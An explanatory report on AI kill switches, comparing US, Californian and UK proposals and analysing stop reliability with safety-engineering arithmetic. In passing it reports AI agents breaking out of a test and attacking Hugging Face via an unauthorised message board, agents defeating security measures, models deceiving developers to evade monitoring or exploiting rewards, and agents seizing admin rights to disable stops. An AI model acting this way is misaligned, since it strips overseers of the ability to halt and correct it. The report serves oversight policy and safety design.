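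The bill would probably not have covered the June withdrawal either, because finding a way around a model's safeguards is not one of the listed incidents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as a response to both episodes in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would leave that law unchanged, so a future government could use it in the same way.

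#### The order and the appeal

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and report the incident and the order to Congress.

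The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and not responding would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

These provisions protect the company better than they protect its customers. A hospital that relied on the model would have no right of appeal under the bill. An order also has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it, although the restart conditions were among the most contentious parts of the June episode.

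A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its system, or about $137 million a day, could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop. But the government could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and ignoring a court is much riskier than paying a fine.

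#### Status and rival bills

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January. The bill had one Republican cosponsor, which is little support for a bill that has to pass that quickly.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by first proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the company has to go to court after the stop. Anthropic's draft gives the government more latitude in one way, because it could act on a risk without waiting for an incident. Safety advocates considered the draft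 weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

That draft would also override some state laws. So would the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, and Lieu also favours this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

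If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill, two departments would hold overlapping powers to stop an AI system. They would need to agree beforehand on which acts first, especially if one preferred to slow a system down and the other to shut it off.

### California's proposals

In 2024, California lawmakers tried to make shutdown capability a legal requirement through SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Perez explains that this meant halting the training, the model itself, and every version of it under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would use the shutdown, taking into account the risk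 of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The bill gave no public authority the power to order a shutdown, so the decision stayed with the company. It was clearer than Lieu's bill about what the switch had to halt, because Lieu's bill does not define "shut down". Neither bill could make a developer stop copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, Newsom argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and objected to applying stringent standards even to basic functions, regardless of how people used a system. These objections concerned the bill's general approach more than the idea of a shutdown.

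The state's next major AI safety law, SB 53, was less demanding. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft, developers would have to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model, but would not have to maintain that ability. The final law requires them to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It gives officials no power to interrupt the model after receiving such a report.

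Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the incidents of summer 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat security measures. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. An executive order cannot by itself create a general power to shut down private companies' models, so Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the law.

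The recommendations California published on 18 November would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and that the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

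Requiring a company to demonstrate that it can stop its AI system is better than requiring it to "maintain" the ability. Lieu's bill makes a government check mandatory only after an emergency order, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until it is needed. A demonstration could also reveal scheduled jobs that keep running, or customers with no fallback. It would have to be realistic, because halting a copy of the model on a test server would show little about halting the one that millions of people use.

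If the state could order a system stopped only after the company refused to stop it, the company, which knows its system best, would have the first chance to act. But a company that spends two days investigating has not clearly refused. In June, OpenAI's staff examined the agents' message board and decided in good faith to let the test continue. Legislators would need to define refusal, perhaps by setting a deadline after which inaction counts as refusal.

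California is better placed than most states to enforce such an order because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to Newsom's executive order. The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators could introduce bills after their scheduled return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The British government's objection

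Britain has jurisdiction over far fewer companies. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in early September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems on national security grounds. One of them, Lord Clement-Jones, argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system. The Labour MP Alex Sobel later supported a similar proposal in the House of Commons, according to the Russian-language report *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (hronika.info, 2026).

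The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, gives the main reason as that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or somebody developed a similar one abroad.

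Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has warned about the risks of advanced AI, found the British parliament's rejection of an AI kill switch understandable. He thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the companies that run the infrastructure cooperated, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

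The government's reason is strong when the danger comes from abroad. If an American model were attacking British banks from a data centre in Texas, blocking British customers would leave the attack running and might take the same model away from the banks' own security teams. The government showed that a national switch would be insufficient, but one could still be useful in other cases. If a model used in British hospitals began recommending dangerous doses, stopping its use in Britain would protect British patients even if hospitals in other countries carried on using it. A British order could also reach a British data centre running a rogue agent.

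In October, the government sought different powers over foreign AI companies through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and sanction those that did not comply. A model could fall within the bill if, for example, an energy company depended on it. The amendment mainly concerns gathering evidence, which officials would also need before ordering a system stopped.

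Smith objects that ministers introduced the amendment so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. Another worry is that extra regulation could slow British access to new models. The country depends on foreign models because it has no comparable developer of its own. Smith cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This dependence makes delays more harmful, but it also gives the government more reason to know what could go wrong with the models.

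*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His appeal is consistent with the government's view that a national switch isn't enough. An international agreement would still have to settle which country could order a company to stop, and what would happen if the company's own government disagreed.

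### Whether a court should decide first

The main laws and proposals allocate authority very differently:

| Law or proposal | Must companies be able to stop the system? | Who could order a stop? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it is high-risk | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall, but not use of the built-in stop | A breach of the rules, or a risk |
| Korea's informatization law | No, the minister may only recommend it | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
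| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, before training | No public authority | Not applicable |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| California's November report | Yes, and they must demonstrate it | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |

People who want the government to be able to act immediately can point out that a company loses money by stopping its system, while the harm from continuing may fall on others. They can also argue that a government without a dedicated power will improvise one, as the US government did in June. Lieu's bill would at least require consultation, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. Supporters add that people are more willing to use a technology that can be reliably stopped.

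Opponents have good reason to fear that officials would use the power for other purposes. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company reportedly refused to change the safety settings of models it supplied under a contract. A federal court blocked the designation. A government that could take a company's main product offline would have much more leverage in such a dispute, and if the law defined "incident" as broadly as Lieu's bill does, it could probably find one to cite. Honest officials could also make mistakes, because they usually know less about a system than its developer.

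Requiring a court's permission first would make both abuse and error less likely, but it would take time. Suppose a faulty system causes $10 million of harm an hour, stopping it costs its users $2 million an hour, and a court takes 24 hours to decide. Let *p* be the probability that officials are right about the fault. Stopping the system during those 24 hours costs $48 million and prevents an average of *p* × $240 million of harm, so officials should act without waiting if:

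*p* > 48 ÷ 240, or 20%

The threshold would be the same if the court took two hours or two weeks, because the harm from leaving the system running and the losses from stopping it grow at the same rate. A slower court only makes the wrong choice more harmful. The disagreement is therefore more about how often officials would be right than how slow courts are. Someone who expects them to be right half the time should let them act first, but should insist on a court if they expect officials to abuse the power nine times out of ten.

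The probability also depends on the rules, because officials are likely to order a stop on weaker evidence if they don't have to justify it soon afterwards. A possible compromise is to let them act at once but make the order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it. On the figures above, a mistaken order would then cost users at most $144 million before a judge had to approve it. Under Lieu's bill, a company that petitioned at the 48-hour deadline could wait seven days for the Secretary's answer, by which time the cost would have reached $336 million, though the company could go to court sooner.

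The compromise works less well if the harm is irreversible or if a wrongful stop does lasting damage in its first few hours, as it could in a hospital. It also requires judges to evaluate technical evidence quickly. Courts could appoint independent experts in advance, and the government could give them the evidence confidentially if publishing it would reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards.

No official or judge could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in time, because nobody knew the agents were OpenAI's until days after it ended. Faster reporting of earlier warning signs might have helped more than a new power to order a stop. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's experts recommend reducing the state's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents to 48 hours. OpenAI's staff found the agents' unauthorised message board in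 late June, about two weeks before the break-in. A 48-hour rule would have given officials time to ask questions, if it had covered incidents inside a company's own tests.

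## How much safety interruptibility provides

A legal power to stop an AI system is useful only if the system then stops. Companies and officials often say they can stop a system without saying what kind of fault they have in mind, how long the stop would take, or whether anyone has tried it, which makes the claim too vague to check.

### A claim that someone can test

An organisation can make the claim testable by filling in five details. For the benefits system and the accounts agent, they might be:

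| | Benefits system | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults the stop covers | A sudden rise in wrong refusals | Wrong or duplicate payments, mass deletions, a stolen login |
| Who can use it | The technician on duty, without asking a manager | Any of three named employees, at any hour |
| How long it takes | 15 minutes from the decision | 10 minutes from the decision |
| What may carry on | Automated payments | Payments the bank has already sent |
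| How often it may fail | At most 1 time in 100 | At most 1 time in 50 |

A drill could show that any of these is false. The time limits start when somebody decides to stop the system, so each organisation also needs to know how long it takes to notice a fault.

The faults have to be specific because a stop that suits one fault may be wrong for another. Similarly, Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because people may want an agent to behave differently in different situations.

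Safety also depends on who can use the stop. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The oven has a stop, but the child cannot use it. Perez would require the maker of such equipment to fit a marked manual control that anyone present could operate.

Cutting the electricity is a popular last resort for stopping AI, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and lawfully. Officials might struggle to find the right building, and if the company refused to act, they would probably have to go to court first. Colgan and colleagues therefore call cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. They also object that current proposals settle who should decide on a stop but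 not how to carry it out.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alert is more precise. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company described the limit to 31 members of Congress in September 2026. An inspector could test whether OpenAI meets the limit by triggering a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

### Probability of failure on demand

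Engineers already have a way to rate devices that sit idle until something goes wrong. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Under this standard, engineers rate a protective function expected to be needed no more than once a year by estimating its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed.

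The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. At level 1, the function fails between once in 10 times and once in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so at level 4 it fails between once in 10,000 times and once in 100,000. If a plant needs a protective function more than once a year, engineers use dangerous failures per hour instead.

An idle device can break without anyone noticing. A shutdown valve may rust open and stay that way for years, because nobody has tried to close it. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which are meant to reveal hidden failures so that someone can repair them. If hidden failures occur at a rate of *λ* a year and engineers test the device every *T* years, then for small values of *λ* × *T*:

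average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λ* × *T* ÷ 2

The 2 is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests.

Suppose the welfare office's stop breaks about once every five years, so *λ* is 0.2. The cause might be an expired password, or a new server that nobody added to the shutdown script. Testing the stop more often makes a large difference:

| How often the office tests the stop | Average chance that it is broken |
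|---|---:|
| Every week | 0.2% |
| Every month | 0.8% |
| Every year | 10% |
| Not once in five years | 37% |

By the end of the five years without a test, the chance that the stop is broken has reached 63%.

AI systems probably need more frequent tests than valves, because people change them more often. Each new model, login or supplier could break the stop, so the office should test it after every change as well as on a schedule. The test has to use the real controls. Engineers in process plants sometimes check whether a shutdown valve is stuck by moving it only part of the way, which avoids halting production. The welfare office could similarly stop automated refusals for one district for ten minutes. This wouldn't prove the stop works everywhere, but staff could do it every week.

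Drills alone can't establish a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that its stop fails at most 1 time in 100, the office would need about 300 drills without a failure, which would take 25 years at one a month. Plant engineers can draw on failure records from many similar valves and sensors. AI companies have no comparable shared records, so a claim of 99.9% reliability for an AI kill switch would be mostly guesswork.

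### Why detection is usually the limit

Suppose a system has 0.5 serious faults a year, or one every two years. Staff notice 40% of them in time, and the stop then works 90% of the time. If *f* is the number of faults a year, *d* the share that staff notice in time and *s* the share of attempts in which the stop works, then:

faults a year that nobody stops in time = *f* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

This gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or 0.32 a year. If the owner buys a much better switch that works 99.9% of the time, the figure falls only to 0.30. Even a perfect switch would leave 0.30, because staff still miss 60% of the faults. Improving detection does far more:

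| Share of faults noticed in time | Stop works 90% of the time | Stop works 99.9% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The better switch becomes worth buying once detection is good. At 95% detection, it cuts the remaining faults by almost two-thirds.

Under IEC 61508, engineers would rate the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. By that method, the system with 40% detection has a probability of failure on demand of 64%, far too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. A company that advertised its switch as 90% reliable would be leaving out detection, which fails 60% of the time.

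Better monitoring is possible, at least for some faults. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori of agents that drift, one reasonable-looking step at a time, until they break a rule. A simple monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A fast agent can take that many steps in a few seconds, so a person might not be able to act on the warning in time, but an automatic stop could.

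Noticing a problem in time helps only if somebody then acts. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. They have the training, the authority and a working aircraft, yet they abandoned the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Most of the others presumably ended in an ordinary landing, from which pilots would learn that carrying on is fine.

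Reminding people to use a stop button may help. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. This is only one incident, but the escalator had a button both times, so the difference must have come mainly from the people nearby.

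### When the system can defeat the stop

These calculations assume that a safety device is no more likely to fail when it is needed, as with a valve that rusts at the same rate whether or not the plant is in danger. But an AI agent might interfere with its stop mechanism precisely when somebody has reason to use it, and then an average failure rate can be badly misleading.

Suppose 95% of serious faults are ordinary, and a stop works in 99.9% of them. In the other 5%, the agent has gained administrator rights and works against the stop, which then succeeds only 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 4.6% instead of 0.1%, and about 98% of the failures come from that 5% of faults. Those are probably also the faults in which people most need the stop. A company could run a thousand drills of ordinary faults without discovering this weakness.

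A second switch may not help if the same failure can disable both. Two switches that each fail independently 1 time in 100 will both fail only 1 time in 10,000. But if the same administrator account controls both, an agent that takes over the account can disable them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and try to prevent it with devices that have different designs and power supplies. For an AI agent, the switches would need different owners and credentials. The bank's ability to freeze a login is a good second switch for this reason.

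IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, for which engineers calculate probabilities, from systematic failures such as software bugs, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers address systematic failures mainly by following rules for designing and checking a system. An agent's resistance to being stopped is closer to a systematic failure, but harder to address because the agent may learn which conditions defeat the stop.

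Recorded incidents suggest that resistance is still rare. Perez found only two examples among 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like an agent planning to avoid shutdown. However, the data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test. Perez also warns that a more capable system might attempt only what it expects nobody to notice, so a lack of recorded incidents would not show that the danger was small.

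For faults of this kind, a company would do better to have skilled people attack the stop mechanism, using every permission the agent has, and report which attacks they tried and which succeeded. That list is more informative than a percentage, though it covers only the attacks people thought of.

### Published drills and audits

No leading AI developer appears to have published results from a drill in which it stopped a deployed system and measured how long the system took to halt completely. There also seems to be no published outside audit of such a stop. Companies may have run drills privately, and publishing some details would help attackers, but they could publish the times and failure rates without the methods.

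Public information about AI agents is generally poor. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 25 of the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and most revealed almost nothing about how to oversee or stop their agents. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 at least requires developers to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long that would take to reach every endpoint, but they don't have to show that the estimate is right. A voluntary agreement that leading American AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 recommends internal controls and an external auditor or evaluator, but does not mention halting a system.

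Without drills, the best evidence comes from real events. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw two models from everyone. OpenAI's shutdown in July missed a version of the model for ten days, the sort of mistake a drill could have revealed beforehand.

In two recent accidents described by Colgan and colleagues, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An operator who wanted to shut them down could have switched off the backup too, but an official who controlled only the grid connection would have failed both times.

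### What a stop protects against

Supporters of interruptibility argue that people need to be able to stop a system before they can correct anything else about it. If a company discovers that its agent has learned the wrong goal, the company can't safely retrain the agent while the agent is still acting on that goal.

The argument is right about systems that do harm faster than people can repair them, or that interfere with repairs, but it is too strong as a general rule. Staff at the welfare office could correct a mistaken income threshold while the benefits system kept running, and caseworkers could override the wrong decisions afterwards. Stopping a system also doesn't correct its fault, which will still be there when somebody switches the system back on.

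A stop can also cap harm that accumulates. Suppose the accounts agent can make at most 60 payments an hour, of up to $5,000 each. If the company takes four hours to notice a problem and stop the agent, it can pay out at most $1.2 million. If the company takes 15 minutes, the most it can pay out is $75,000. This cap depends on the payment limits as much as on the stop, because without them the agent could empty the account in four hours.

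The third benefit is that a kill switch protects against faults nobody foresaw. A company can set automatic limits only on things it has thought to measure, but a person with a kill switch can stop a system because its behaviour looks wrong, even if they can't explain why. Knight Capital's staff could have stopped the firm's orders on that basis while they looked for the cause.

A kill switch can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, but people still have to recognise that something is wrong, and unforeseen faults are often the hardest to recognise. Perez gives the example of an assistant that drifts from its task so gradually that no single step would justify a stop. The switch's flexibility is valuable mainly when an unforeseen fault is also obvious, such as money leaving an account at $10 million a minute.

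### What it leaves unprotected

#### Instant, irreversible or unnoticed harm

Stopping an agent does not undo harm it has already done. Perez imagines an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The owner could stop the agent within a minute and still have to buy everything back, perhaps at a much worse price.

Perez proposes delaying the moment when certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a file service could keep deleted files recoverable, and an e-mail program could wait before sending a message. If the bank held the accounts agent's larger payments for 24 hours, the company could stop any bad payment it noticed in that time. Perez would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as with an urgent hospital prescription.

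Delaying an agent's actions so that people have time to stop them works well against harm that is fast or irreversible, but not against harm that nobody notices. If the agent pays a fraudulent supplier whose invoices look normal, the company will probably let the payment through even if it has 24 hours to stop it.

#### People who have already received a wrong decision

A kill switch doesn't help a claimant whose benefit the system wrongly refused last week, because that person needs somebody to look at the claim again. Perez accepts this and thinks laws on consumer decisions are right to focus on letting people contest a decision instead of on halting the model. From January 2027, Colorado will let people adversely affected by certain automated decisions request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The EU's AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right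 to an explanation.

A stop can't replace review and appeals, but it is still worth having because a timely stop keeps other claimants from receiving the same wrong decision. Appeals can't do that reliably, as Robodebt showed.

#### Riskier use of AI

A company may take more risks because it has a kill switch, much as Green argues that human oversight can lead people to accept a flawed system. In the example with 40% detection, the switch reduces unstopped faults from 0.5 a year to 0.32. But if managers feel safe enough to give the system more work and wider access, and serious faults double to one a year, 0.64 a year go unstopped. That is more than the 0.5 a year from using the system cautiously with no switch.

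With this stop, the company loses all the benefit if faults increase by more than 56%. If it noticed 95% of faults and its stop worked 99.9% of the time, faults could increase almost twentyfold before that happened. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when the stop is weak, as an untested stop may well be. Supporters can fairly reply that a stop is sometimes meant to allow more risk, as good brakes let people drive faster, but drivers know roughly how good their brakes are. A company should measure how well its stop works, including how often it detects faults, before using the stop to justify giving an agent its bank login.

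#### Owners' incentives

Owners may also decide not to use a working kill switch. Even if one is trivial to build, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall, "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch." Shutting a system down disrupts the owner's business and can help its competitors.

The problem is worst when the harm falls on other people. In the earlier example, a stop cost $2 million and would prevent $50 million of harm, so it was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 4%. If the owner would bear only a tenth of the harm, or $5 million, the stop is worthwhile for the owner only if that chance is above 40%. Between 4% and 40%, an owner who considers only its own costs will leave the system running when it should be stopped.

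Owners sometimes stop their own systems. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts, and in 2018 Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both decisions followed very public harm, when continuing would have been expensive too.

Decisions made before any public harm are better evidence against Vermeer's view. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, but development continued in isolated environments. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some training in February after finding that a model was exploiting flaws in its reward, and had frozen some training environments in April. Perez points out that Anthropic had announced neither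 step at the time. These examples show that companies will accept some delay for safety, but not that they would switch off a profitable product on uncertain evidence.

Laws can change the incentives by making owners pay for harm to others, or by letting an outside authority order a stop. Companies can also commit themselves in advance with a written rule. Under OpenAI's, for example, staff pause an activity if they can't explain a serious alert in time. Such a rule makes it harder for a manager to put off the decision to stop, especially if someone outside the business unit checks that people follow it.

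### The benefits system and the accounts agent

The benefits system is technically easy to stop, and most of its mistakes cause harm over days or weeks. Stopping it within a few hours would therefore prevent much of the harm from a bad update. The office should spend money mainly on detecting bad updates, by counting how many refusals caseworkers and tribunals overturn each day.

The kill switch gives much less protection against the system's other failures. It does nothing about the 2% of decisions that are wrong in ordinary operation, which only review and appeals can correct. It also fails if officials want an unlawful policy to continue. A more reliable switch would not solve either problem. The office may also become less willing to use the switch as it comes to depend on the software.

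People seem to stop AI agents more often than simpler systems. In Perez's data, somebody or something stopped 32% of the systems that acted with little supervision, compared with 18% of those that were not agents. The difference remained after Perez accounted for the type of harm. People may be warier of autonomous systems or have more reason to stop them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The autonomy ratings are also among the least reliable in the study.

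The company that owns the accounts agent has a good incentive to stop it, because the agent is spending the company's own money. But before anyone looks, the agent can do a lot of damage through services the company doesn't control. A stop is worth having, but most of the protection comes from combining it with payment limits, recoverable deletion and a hold on large transfers. These measures give people time to use the stop, and they still work if it fails, provided the agent has no permission to change them.

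The company should plan for that failure too. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that researchers have studied extensively how to prevent a loss of control over AI, but have said very little about what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher proposes a framework for containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. For a mid-sized company, preparation can be fairly simple. Perez recommends keeping essential records offline, where an agent can't alter or delete them, and testing whether staff can restore them. If nobody managed to stop the accounts agent from deleting the company's contracts and ledger over a weekend, staff could restore them on Monday.
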